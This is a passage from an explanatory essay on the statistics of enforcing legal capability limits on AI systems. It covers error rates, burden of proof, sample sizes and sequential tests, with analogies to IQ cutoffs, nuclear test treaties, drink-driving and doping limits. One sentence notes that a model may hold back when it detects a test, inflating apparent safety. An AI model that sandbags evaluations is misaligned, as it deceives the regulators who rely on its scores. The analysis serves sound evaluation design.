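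The speeding example doesn't transfer well to a test this small. Police can use a 99.9% standard because their radar is precise. On this test, being 99.9% sure would take 31 passes, and a system with a true pass rate of 60% would reach 31 only 1.6% of the time.

JCGM also assumes that testers have corrected for all significant systematic effects they recognise, which AI testers can rarely claim. If faulty items could shift the score by up to ten points either way, as in the earlier example, the combined standard error at the ceiling is 9.8 points and the regulator needs 27 passes instead of 26.

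A third option is to test again when the result is close. For nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not give to animals but that occurs naturally in some, JCGM describes a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre and a screening line at 2.37. A sample above the line is only suspect, and the laboratory then runs a confirmation test. According to iTeh's *Statistical methods*, a summary of the standard ISO 10576, testers may add a second stage to reduce the risk of a wrong decision.

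For the AI test, the regulator could treat 27 or more passes on the first 40 tasks as a breach and 13 or fewer as compliance. After any other result, it would set 40 new tasks and find a breach if the system passed at least 49 of all 80. The system with 24 passes would be in breach if it passed at least 25 of the next 40. If the total fell short of 49, the burden of proof would decide the case.

Judging the second test by itself would be a mistake because it would give a system at the ceiling two chances of a false positive. If the regulator repeated the 26-pass test after every inconclusive result, that system's risk of a false positive would rise from 4.0% to 7.7%. Counting all 80 tasks together keeps the risk at 4.0%.

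The table gives each rule's error rates for three true success rates. Systems at 40% and 50% are lawful, and a system at 60% is not.

| Rule | Passes for a finding of breach | System at 40%: wrongly prohibited | System at 50%: wrongly prohibited | System at 60%: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 21 or more | 7.4% | 43.7% | 13.0% |
| Regulator must prove breach, 5% level | 26 or more | 0.1% | 4.0% | 68.3% |
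| The same, guard band of two standard errors | 27 or more | under 0.1% | 1.9% | 78.9% |
| Regulator must prove breach, with a retest | 27 of 40, or 49 of 80 | under 0.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% |
| Developer must prove compliance, 5% level | 15 or more | 68.3% | 96.0% | 0.1% |
| The same, guard band of two standard errors | 14 or more | 78.9% | 98.1% | under 0.1% |

Only the retest lowers one error rate without raising another. It does this by using more tasks, about 72 on average for a system at 60%.

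JCGM calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a capability ceiling, the consumer's risk is the risk of a false negative and the producer's risk is that of a false positive. (Readers of the guide should take care here. It notes that a false acceptance is also known as a false positive, the opposite of the usage here, because a positive result in product testing means that the item passed.)

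These risks also depend on what manufacturers produce. In JCGM's example, 90% of a factory's resistors meet the specification. Out of every 100 resistors, inspectors wrongly reject 7 good ones and accept 1 bad one. They correctly reject the other 9 bad ones, so 7 of the 16 rejected resistors, or 44%, are good.

The same can happen with AI systems. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, 90 with a true rate of 40% and 10 with a true rate of 60%. Under the face-value rule, the regulator would prohibit about 15 of them, and 43% of those would be lawful. If the regulator had to prove a breach, only about 3% of the prohibited systems would be lawful, but 7 of the 10 unlawful ones would be allowed. If developers had to prove compliance, 86% of the prohibited systems would be lawful.

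### Margins for "match" and "no better than"

To test whether a system "matches" people, as in the Sanders and Casar summary, the regulator needs a margin like the one in the drug trials mentioned earlier. Statisticians call a test with such a margin a non-inferiority test.

Suppose that people complete exactly 50% of the tasks and that a system within ten points of them counts as matching them. The regulator's null hypothesis is now that *θ* is at most 40%. A system at 40% would pass 22 or more tasks only 3.9% of the time, so 22 passes are enough to prove a breach. With 24 passes, the regulator can prove that the system matches people but not that it exceeds them. The choice between the bill's two circulating definitions could therefore decide this case even with the same evidence and burden of proof.

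A margin can also help the developer. If the developer only has to show that its system is less than ten points over the ceiling, the null hypothesis is that *θ* is at least 60%, and 18 passes or fewer are enough instead of 14. This in effect raises the ceiling to 60%. Legislators should make that change in the statute, where people can see it, rather than through a statistical margin.

An equivalence test has to rule out a difference in both directions. To show that a system's pass rate is within ten points of 50%, testers would have to reject both "40% or less" and "60% or more". With 40 tasks this is impossible, because rejecting the first takes at least 22 passes and rejecting the second takes at most 18. About 210 tasks would give an 80% chance of rejecting both if the true rate were exactly 50%. A ceiling doesn't require proof of equivalence, since being far above human level is also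 a breach, but the test could be useful when a developer updates an approved system and claims that its capability hasn't changed.

### Turning the rule into an index or a certificate

Two proposals from 2026 set out procedures for judging whether an AI system meets a stated limit. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, calculate a capability index. Where a limit sets a maximum, as a ceiling does, the formula is:

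index = (limit − score) / (upper end of the 95% interval − score)

An index below 1 is unacceptable. With 14 passes out of 40, the score is 35% and the normal interval ends at 49.8%, so the index is 15/14.8, or 1.01. With 15 passes, the index falls to 0.83. Requiring an index of at least 1 is therefore a guard band that puts the burden of proof on the developer. Albertini and colleagues calculate the interval by bootstrap, but simulations have shown that bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small tests.

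They tried the index on two industrial systems, which estimate free deck space on oil platforms and detect card fraud. The four practitioners they interviewed considered it suitable. But a high index can mislead because it rises with the number of tasks. A system that scored 45% on 1,600 tasks would have an index of 2.05, which the scheme labels "excellent", although its true rate is probably only five points below the ceiling.

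*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) borrows its scheme from aviation, where engineers must keep the probability of a flight-control failure to one in a billion per hour. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate and issue a pass-or-fail certificate. This division of labour would suit a capability ceiling because the public authority would make the value judgments, leaving testers only a calculation.

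Their statistical tool is less suited to testing a capability ceiling. It estimates how often small random changes to an input make a neural network misclassify it, and it assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, after a transformation if necessary. Levy and Perl acknowledge that this doesn't always hold, for example when testers introduce random spelling errors into a language model's input. The tool came within 1% of exact results, but the networks in that comparison had only about 300 neurons.

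### How many tasks it takes to detect a breach

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size. With 40 tasks and a regulator who must prove a breach, the power against a system at 60% is only 31.7%. The number of tasks for a chosen power comes from two requirements on the score at which the regulator acts:

1. A system at the ceiling must reach it only 5% of the time, so it must be 1.645 standard errors above 50%. With *n* tasks, the standard error there is √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*).
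2. A system at 60% must reach it 80% of the time, so it must be 0.842 standard errors below 60%, where the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/*n*).
3. The two distances must add up to the ten points between 50% and 60%.
4. Solving for *n* gives ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49)/0.1)², or about 153 tasks.

An exact calculation puts the number of tasks needed slightly higher, because passes come in whole numbers. That number grows very quickly as the true rate approaches the ceiling.

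| True success rate | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 37 |
| 60% | about 153 |
| 55% | about 617 |
| 52% | about 3,870 |

Detecting an excess half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. The 40-task test is adequate for catching systems at 70% or more, and a legislature could accept that if small excesses did little harm. It should then state that the test can miss small excesses, because people might otherwise take "no breach proved" as evidence that the system is under the limit.

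All these figures assume independent tasks. If the regulator took four tasks from each source, and results within a source were as strongly correlated as those from the mathematics templates discussed earlier, it would need about 490 tasks instead of 153.

### Proving that a capability is absent

For dangers where one success is enough, such as an attack on a power grid, the difficult result to interpret is a clean sheet, a test with no successes at all. The rule of three gives the highest success rate that such a result leaves plausible:

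1. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a model fails all ten attempts at a cyber range such as The Last Ones, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%, or about one success in four attempts. No finite number of failures brings that limit to zero, so a developer can't prove by testing that a model complies with a law forbidding any success. A law that requires such proof has to set a maximum success rate above zero.

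Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of a false all-clear below 5% takes 299 clean trials if the dangerous rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The largest of the eight safety test suites Kaur analyzed had 2,100 prompts. A model that produced harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used suite with 520 prompts.

Requiring zero successes can also fail developers whose systems are within the limit. A system with a true success rate of 0.5%, half of a 1% limit, would get through 299 trials without a success only 22% of the time.

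Testing alone cannot realistically demonstrate failure rates as low as those in aviation, because showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. According to Levy and Perl, aviation also relies on DO-178, a standard that controls how engineers develop the software.

Improving the quality of test attempts can provide more evidence than adding more attempts. Kaur gives an example in which an expert campaign elicits harmful behaviour 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. A campaign that elicits no harmful behaviour is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. Equally strong evidence from a fixed set of prompts would require about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many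 prompts the expert tries. Testers also have to measure the 90% rate on a model known to have the capability, and the measured rate would be too high for a model that holds back when it detects a test.

Failing to find a dangerous capability does not prove that a model lacks it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests couldn't yet rule out a given harmful capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied exact tests to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited conclusions that a model lacked a dangerous capability were based on too few trials to support the policy claims made with them.

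For tasks with many steps, the meaning of a clean sheet also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones. The AI gets ten attempts at each milestone, starting from a state the testers have prepared, and fails all 40. The testers want to show with 97.5% confidence that the AI has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

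This record supports the claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the AI back to the beginning, but for only ten if the AI keeps its progress. The record is compatible with a success rate of almost 9% at each milestone. At that rate, an AI that has to start again will very rarely get the four successes in a row that it needs, while one that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total.

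The calculation also assumes that the AI does no better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared state, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this. Their framework lets an evaluator answer "unresolved", which a court can't do.

### Testing the same system many times

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test. If a regulator runs 20 independent tests on a system exactly at the ceiling, each with a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The tests might cover 20 domains or be routine checks on one product over several years.

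The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-positive risk by the number of tests, so a 5% risk spread over 20 tests allows 0.25% for each. With 40 tasks per test, the regulator would need 30 passes instead of 26, and each test would detect a system with a true pass rate of 60% only 3.5% of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the Simes correction, which uses p-values. A p-value is the chance that a system at the limit would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Testers sort the 20 p-values and compare the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. If any p-value is at or below its threshold, they conclude that the system has crossed at least one limit. The method is less strict than Bonferroni when several results are moderately suspicious, but it doesn't identify which limit the system crossed.

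If all 20 tests measure the same capability of an unchanged system, the regulator should combine them into one test of 800 tasks rather than use either correction. The combined test would detect a system at 60% almost every time.

When the tests cover different domains and the developer must prove compliance in every one, each added test makes a lawful system more likely to fail at least one. A lawful system with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has about a 1% chance of passing them all.

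A regulator can also go wrong within a single test by checking the result after every few tasks and stopping once it looks bad enough. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that anyone who keeps collecting data and checking it against a fixed 5% threshold will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for testing language models with fewer samples, explains that ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness.

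Both papers use e-values to solve this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. For the 50% ceiling, the regulator could start with a stake of one unit and multiply it by 1.2 after every pass and by 0.8 after every failure. If the system is exactly at the ceiling, the two factors average to 1, so the regulator can't expect to gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%, however often the regulator checks the results.

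After 24 passes and 16 failures, the stake is 1.2^24 × 0.8^16, or about 2.2 units, far short of 20. Reaching 20 units by the fortieth task takes 30 passes instead of 26, because the regulator is free to stop at any time. But the regulator can also continue testing. If the system's true pass rate is 60%, the stake would almost certainly reach 20 units eventually, after about 150 tasks on average, whereas a fixed test of 153 tasks misses one such system in five.

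Sequential tests can also stop early in the developer's favour. The sequential probability ratio test keeps the same running total but adds a lower threshold at which the regulator clears the system. To limit the risk of finding a breach to 5% when a system's true success rate is 50%, and the risk of clearing it to 20% when the true rate is 60%, the regulator finds a breach if the total reaches 16 units and clears the system if it falls to 0.21. The test takes about 95 tasks on average when the true rate is 60% and 66 when it is 50%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when a dangerous capability is absent.

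These error rates hold only for the two success rates chosen in advance. A system with a 55% success rate is unlawful, but this test would clear it about 64% of the time, so the regulator should set the higher rate at the smallest breach it considers important.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also lets auditors choose which tasks to try next, based on the results so far, without losing control of the false alarm rate. This helps find a weakness in some group of cases. It doesn't suit a ceiling on average success over a whole class of tasks, because an auditor who kept choosing tasks the system was good at would get a high score even from a system within the ceiling.

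A developer has the opposite incentive to a regulator, whose repeated tests produce more false positives. Letting a developer retest until its system passes produces more false negatives. Under the face-value rule, a system at 60% has a 13% chance of a lawful score on one test and a 50% chance of at least one in five tests. If the regulator must prove a breach and any result short of proof clears the system permanently, the same system has a 68% chance of being cleared on the first test and a 90% chance within two. Even if the developer must prove compliance, a system just over the ceiling has a 56% chance of being approved within 20 tests.

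Some pollution law prevents this by not letting a retest excuse a failed test. The Environmental Appeals Board (1992), which hears appeals over US pollution permits, considered a wastewater permit for Jacksonville, Florida, that counted a single test killing more than half of the test organisms as a violation. The board held that Florida's standards did not allow the city to disregard a failed test until a second one confirmed it. Such a rule stops polluters from retesting until they pass, but anyone who has to take many tests will probably fail one by chance.

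A fairer rule would make the developer register every test before it starts and count all the results together. If the developer of the 60% system had to combine its five tests, its chance of a lawful score over the 200 tasks would fall from 50% to about 0.3%. The rule would also have to define when a modified system counts as new. Otherwise a developer could discard its earlier results by making a trivial change, while one that had really reduced its system's capability would still have the old results counted against it.

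## How other legal limits deal with measurement error

Courts and regulators already enforce numerical limits with imperfect instruments. The table sets out five such limits.

| Limit | Size of the measurement error | Who must prove the case | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ of 70, for exemption from the US death penalty | standard error of 2 to 3 points | the prisoner | a score up to 75 lets the prisoner bring other evidence |
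| 150 kilotons, for underground nuclear tests | about a factor of two either way, from seismic waves | no court; each government judged the other | one or two slight breaches a year |
| 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood, for drivers in England and Wales | standard deviation of about 2 mg | the prosecution | the laboratory subtracts 6 mg |
| 1,000 ng of salbutamol per ml of urine, for athletes | standard error of up to 100 ng | the anti-doping body, then the athlete | action only above 1,200 ng |
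| Pollution above the standard in 10% of a river's samples | about 7 percentage points with 20 samples | depends on the rule | none, or a 90% confidence test |

### One IQ score close to 70

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability, but it left the states to work out how to enforce the ban. Doctors and most states look for intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills (adaptive deficits), and onset in childhood. IQ tests are the main evidence of intellectual functioning. The average score is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so the usual cutoff of 70 is two standard deviations below average.

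Florida's courts applied that line literally, so a prisoner without a score of 70 or below could not present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, and the sentencing court had excluded the two scores below 70. *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death Penalty* reports that three examiners' scores at his hearing were 73, 80 and 71, so his disability claim failed.

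In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down Florida's rule that a person who scored above 70 on an IQ test could not present further evidence of intellectual disability. The standard error was 2.16 points on one common IQ test and 2.30 on another. The majority treated a score of 71 as a range from 66 to 76 with 95% confidence, which implies a standard error of about 2.5. With that error, a person whose true IQ was exactly 70 would score 71 or more about 42% of the time and be barred from presenting the rest of their evidence.

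The Court held that a prisoner whose score falls within the test's margin of error must be allowed to present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about everyday life. It did not move the line to 75, so a score within that margin does not settle the question, and the prisoner still has to prove the disability. Hall did not challenge the states that used a fixed cutoff of 75 or higher. Under such a cutoff, a single test would shut out a person with a true IQ of 70 only about 1.4% of the time.

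The majority also recognised that repeating a test doesn't remove every error. If a test is flawed, or examiners keep giving it in the same flawed way, a person can get similar wrong scores each time. The standard error doesn't account for this kind of error, just as a confidence interval for an AI's score doesn't account for broken test items.

### Five scores and no formula

Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner, had IQ scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The state required him to prove an IQ of 70 or below, along with the other two elements, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). All five scores were above 70, but the error range for the 72 was 69 to 75.

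A federal trial court called it a close case, considered Smith's adaptive deficits and found that he had proved his disability. The appeals court affirmed in 2023, relying on the low end of the error range for his lowest score. The Supreme Court sent the case back for clarification, and the appeals court replied that it had weighed all the evidence together. The Supreme Court then agreed to decide how courts should treat several scores, but on 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have agreed to hear the case. It did not announce the vote, but The New Republic inferred a 5–4 split from the separate opinions. The dismissal left Smith's victory in place. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life or Death Decision* (2026), it also left states to decide how to treat several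 scores.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent argues that courts need sound methods for combining scores, and it approves three:

- A composite score combines the results statistically into one estimate, usually with a smaller error than any single test.
- The median is a reasonable estimate if the 95% ranges of all the scores overlap.
- An expert can judge where the scores cluster.

Alito considered the appeals court's use of the lowest score indefensible, because values at the edge of a confidence interval are less likely than values near its centre, and the court had relied on the low end of the interval around the lowest score. He gave the example of someone with five scores of 100, five in the 90s, one in the 80s and one of 71. The 71 is obviously an outlier, but under the lowest-score rule the other eleven scores could not settle the matter. He also objected that the later ruling showed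 only that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or lower, when Smith had to prove that it was.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a concurrence that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, replied that no party had asked for a single mandatory formula. Alabama had suggested five possible methods, but the three experts at the hearing had used none of them. They had read the scores alongside other evidence and applied their clinical judgment, as the American Psychological Association's handbook describes. Sotomayor also saw no sign of confusion in the lower courts. Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts evaluated several scores.

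Most simple methods go against Smith. His median score is 74, his average is 74.6 and his highest score is 78. The composite is less predictable, as a rough calculation shows:

1. The average of 74.6 is 25.4 points below 100.
2. Averages of several tests vary less across the population than scores on one test. If *k* tests have a correlation of *r* with one another, the variance shrinks to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of its usual size.
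3. Dividing 25.4 by the square root of that fraction puts the average back on the usual IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15.
4. With five tests and *r* at 0.9, the composite is 73.5. With *r* at 0.7, it is 70.9.

The composite is lower than the average because doing badly on five different tests is rarer than doing equally badly on one. If each test has an independent standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval is about 70.8 to 76.3 under the first assumption and 67.8 to 73.9 under the second. Alito would let a court reject the claim unless the interval reaches 70 or below. A court could therefore reject Smith's claim on this basis under the first assumption but not under the second, even though his five scores are the same.

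This supports Sotomayor's view that the Court had too little evidence to choose a formula. It also supports Alito's complaint that, without a formula, these cases become "battles of experts". The trial court had said that the outcome depended largely on which expert it believed. Sotomayor replied that Alito's third method also depends on an expert's judgment. She is right, but her objection doesn't apply to his other methods.

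An AI regulator would face the same choice if it combined several benchmarks into one verdict. The correlations that Epoch AI found between different kinds of benchmark are low enough for the choice between an average and a composite to matter. The regulator has an advantage over the judges in *Hamm* because it can choose the formula before it faces a particular defendant.

### One high score that settles the case

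Under Oklahoma's formula, a defendant who has ever scored 76 or above on a recognised, individually administered IQ test can't count as intellectually disabled. Ronnie Fuston had scores of 59, 69, 75 and 81, and because of the 81 he didn't get a hearing on whether he was intellectually disabled.

*Fuston v. Quick* (Tymkovich, 2026), a federal appeals court decision of 21 August, upheld this result. The state court had assumed a margin of five points, so the range for the score of 81 reached down to 76, still over the line. It had distinguished *Hall* because that case did not involve a score well above the margin alongside others below it. The appeals court did not decide whether Oklahoma's rule was a good one, because federal courts can overturn a state court's application of the law in such cases only if it was unreasonable under clearly established Supreme Court precedent. The Supreme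 Court had never said how to treat several scores.

Oklahoma's rule lets one high score outweigh all the others, the reverse of the lowest-score rule that Alito criticised. It also becomes stricter with each additional test. A person with a true IQ of 70 has about a 1.4% chance of scoring 76 or more on one test, but about a 13% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests if the errors are independent. Alito's median method wouldn't have resolved Fuston's case, because a range of five points around 59 doesn't overlap with one around 81.

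One argument still supports giving high scores more weight. Alito cited psychologists who say that fatigue, anxiety and lack of effort lower a score, while little can raise it above a person's real ability. Sotomayor cited the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which argued that when several scores are close to the cutoff, the true score may be lower than any of them. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, but that effect normally pulls an estimate back towards the average, so the composite calculation is a better reason for its claim.

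The argument about high scores only partly applies to AI. One strong result can be more informative than several poor ones, because poor results can miss hidden ability, but contamination and cheating can also inflate a score. A rule that treated any single score above the ceiling as decisive would need a separate check that neither had inflated it.

The larger difference is that IQ is fairly stable. Smith's five scores stayed within six points over about 35 years, and experts on both sides thought the pattern was consistent. A developer can change an AI's score in a day by giving the AI new tools or more computing time. Publishers of IQ tests also estimate their standard errors from large samples of people, and courts can treat five points as a generous allowance. AI tests have no comparable figure, and the rule for counting cheating can affect the result far more than sampling error does.

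### A treaty limit measured from another continent

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit.

American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. The basic formula was:

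magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield)

The slope *b* was about 0.8. The constant *a* depended on the rock around the explosion and beneath the test site. Even with a good value for *a*, an estimate based on one type of wave could be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction at 95% confidence. A lawful test of exactly 150 kilotons could therefore be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons.

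With errors of that size, a country that keeps to the limit can appear to break it. If a country carried out ten tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one estimate came out above 200. The two governments had partly allowed for mistakes in a separate understanding, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation. That understanding covered the difficulty of predicting how large an explosion would be, but did not specify how much measurement error either side should accept.

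The constant was the more serious problem. American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits the waves better, so an explosion there produced a magnitude roughly a third of a unit higher than an equal one in Nevada. With *b* at 0.8, the uncorrected Nevada formula would overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of about 2.6, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons would appear to be about 390.

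The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, though it acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. It repeated the charge in later years. Many seismologists disagreed because they thought the government's correction for the Kazakh rock was too small. They also found that the Soviet tests, taken as a group, were consistent with a country observing the limit. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in 1988.

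No court or neutral body could settle the dispute, so neither side formally had the burden of proof. The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped to determine the constant. But the exchange depended on ratification, which stalled partly because of American doubts about verification. Those doubts persisted partly because the countries had not exchanged the data that could have reduced them.

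The two governments first measured explosions at each other's sites in 1988. In the American method, engineers ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it. From that speed they could estimate the yield to within about 30%, without relying on distant seismic waves. A new protocol, which came into force in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test, gave each side the right to make such measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons.

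A similar bias could affect an AI ceiling. If a regulator studied one company's systems to estimate how much a model gains from better software, the correction might be wrong for another company's systems. Access to each developer's system, with the developer's own tools, would be the equivalent of an on-site measurement. It would still only be a better test, because capability produces nothing like a shock wave that can be measured directly. An explosion's yield also never changes afterwards, so both sides could keep improving their estimates of it, whereas a developer may have modified its model by the time the experts agree.

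### Alcohol and drugs in the body

In England and Wales, the long-standing drink-drive limit is 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood, and the prosecution has to prove that a driver was over it. Before reporting a result, the laboratory subtracts 6 mg from readings up to 100 mg and 6% from higher ones. Six milligrams is about three standard deviations, so a driver exactly at the limit would be reported as over it only about once in 700 analyses. A reading of 85 is reported as 79, which is under the limit, and a reading of 87 is reported as 81, which is still over it.

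Drivers have two protections against measurement error in breath tests. The driver gives two samples, and the law uses the lower reading. Police have also usually not prosecuted below 40 micrograms per 100 ml of breath, although the limit is 35. The law favours the prosecution on a different point, by presuming that the driver had at least as much alcohol in the body when driving as in the later sample.

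American courts have disagreed about whether prosecutors must allow for measurement error. In *State v. Boehmer* (1980), a Hawaii appeals court held that the state had to show a driver was over the limit after allowing for the breath machine's margin of error. Alaska's legislature chose the opposite rule, under which the normal tolerance of a properly calibrated machine doesn't affect the result. The practical difference is that Hawaii's law concerned the alcohol in the driver's blood, which the machine only estimated, while Alaska's made the reading itself an element of the offence.

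An AI law that similarly prohibited a score instead of a capability would depend on the quality of the test far more than a drink-driving law does. Laboratories can check their machines against solutions with a known amount of alcohol, but no one can supply a reference AI whose true capability is known. An AI test can therefore give consistent scores without anyone knowing how inaccurate they are.

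The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) adds its allowance for measurement error to the limit instead of subtracting it from the result. For salbutamol, an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per ml of urine. WADA allows laboratories a standard error of at most 100 nanograms per ml. Multiplying this by 1.645, for 95% confidence, gives a guard band of about 165. Adding that to the threshold gives about 1,165, which WADA rounds up to 1,200.

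This covers laboratory error, but urine is only indirect evidence of how much of the drug someone took. The rules therefore let an athlete who is over the limit try to prove that a permitted dose caused the result. The cyclist Chris Froome had a reading of about 2,000 in 2017, before correction for how concentrated his urine was. Cycling's governing body closed the case in 2018 without a penalty, after WADA accepted that the result was not a violation. A guard band based on laboratory error could not have resolved the dispute, which was about how the body processes the drug. Disputes over AI ceilings are likely to be similar, with both sides accepting the score but disagreeing about what it shows.

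A decision limit can also fail because the evidence behind it is weak. Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian skier, tested positive for growth hormone in 2011. The body produces this hormone naturally, so WADA had set its limits by studying levels in athletes. The Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned his ban in 2013. It accepted that the test was sound and saw many signs that he had used the hormone, but it found that the skiing federation had not proved the limits reliable. A regulator that sets an AI ceiling at a human level could lose a case in the same way if it had tested too few people or couldn't justify excluding some of them.

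### Polluted rivers and the reversed null hypothesis

The US Clean Water Act requires states to list the waters that fail their quality standards, and listing leads to a clean-up plan. For many pollutants, federal guidance long treated a river as impaired if more than 10% of its samples exceeded the permitted concentration. States applied this to the raw percentage, so three samples above that concentration out of 20 were enough to list a river. A river that exceeded the concentration exactly 10% of the time would have met the standard, but with 20 samples it would have had about a 32% chance of being listed.

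Florida adopted a statistical test in 2001. The state presumes that a river is clean and lists it only if the samples show, with 90% confidence, that it exceeds the standard more than 10% of the time. With 20 samples, at least five must exceed the standard. The false positive rate for a river exactly at the 10% limit falls to about 4%, but a river that exceeds the standard 25% of the time now goes unlisted 41% of the time, compared with 9% under the old rule.

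Reversing the null hypothesis changes the result again. If the state presumes that a river is polluted and demands 90% confidence that the rate of bad samples is below 10%, even 20 clean samples out of 20 are too few, because a river with a rate of exactly 10% would produce that record 12% of the time. It takes 22 clean samples to bring this chance below 10%. A river with three bad samples out of 20 is impaired under both the old rule and the reverse presumption, but unlisted under Florida's rule.

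Environmental groups sued over Florida's rule, which the state had described as a method for identifying polluted rivers. In 2004, a federal appeals court ordered a closer examination of whether the rule had in effect changed the state's water quality standards, which would have required federal approval. Requiring more evidence before classifying a river as polluted can have the same effect as weakening the standard.

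Until the data show otherwise, California presumes that an unlisted river is clean and that a listed one is still polluted. For conventional pollutants, the state lists a river if the data reject a bad-sample rate of 10% or less, and removes it if they reject a rate of 25% or more. The gap between these rates makes removal achievable. At the 10% significance level, two bad samples out of 20 are few enough to reject a rate of 25%, but even 20 clean samples could not show that the rate is below 10%.

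An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by presuming a new system lawful until a test shows a breach, and a prohibited system unlawful until its developer proves that a modified version is well below the ceiling. The comparison is weaker for measurement, because chemists have standard methods for measuring a pollutant and a river doesn't behave differently when sampled. Rivers also usually change slowly enough for a state to collect several years of data before deciding, while an AI may be replaced by a newer model within months.

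## Weighing a wrongful prohibition against a missed breach

With 24 passes out of 40, the regulator could reach either verdict, depending on its decision rule. Choosing between rules requires a judgment about how bad each error would be. The regulator can use decision theory to convert that judgment into a threshold probability of breach, above which it should prohibit the system.

### The expected-cost rule

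Let *q* be the posterior probability of a breach, which combines the test results with what the regulator believed beforehand. C_FP is the loss from a false positive (a wrongful prohibition) and C_FN is the loss from a false negative (a missed breach).

1. Prohibiting the system is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP.
2. Allowing it is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected cost is *q* × C_FN.
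3. Prohibiting is cheaper when *q* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *q*) × C_FP.
4. Solving for *q*, the regulator should prohibit when *q* is greater than C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold of proof depends only on how harmful a wrongful prohibition is relative to a missed breach. If both errors become ten times as harmful, the threshold stays the same, so high stakes alone are no reason to demand more or less proof.

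The earlier example shows how to turn the threshold into a test score. In it, 90 of every 100 systems are lawful, with a true success rate of 40%, and the other ten are unlawful, with a rate of 60%. A pass is 1.5 times as likely from an unlawful system, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely from a lawful one. With 24 passes and 16 failures, the evidence favours a breach by a factor of 1.5^8, or about 26. The odds of a breach were 1 to 9 before the test, so they are now about 2.8 to 1, a probability of 74%.

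| Relative costs | Prohibit if the probability exceeds | Passes needed out of 40 | Verdict on 24 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | 50% | 23 | prohibit |
| A missed breach costs 99 times as much | 1% | 18 | prohibit |
| A wrongful prohibition costs ten times as much | 91% | 26 | allow |

The result also depends on how common unlawful systems are. If only one system in 100 were unlawful, 24 passes would give a 21% probability of a breach, and the regulator should prohibit the system only under the second set of costs.

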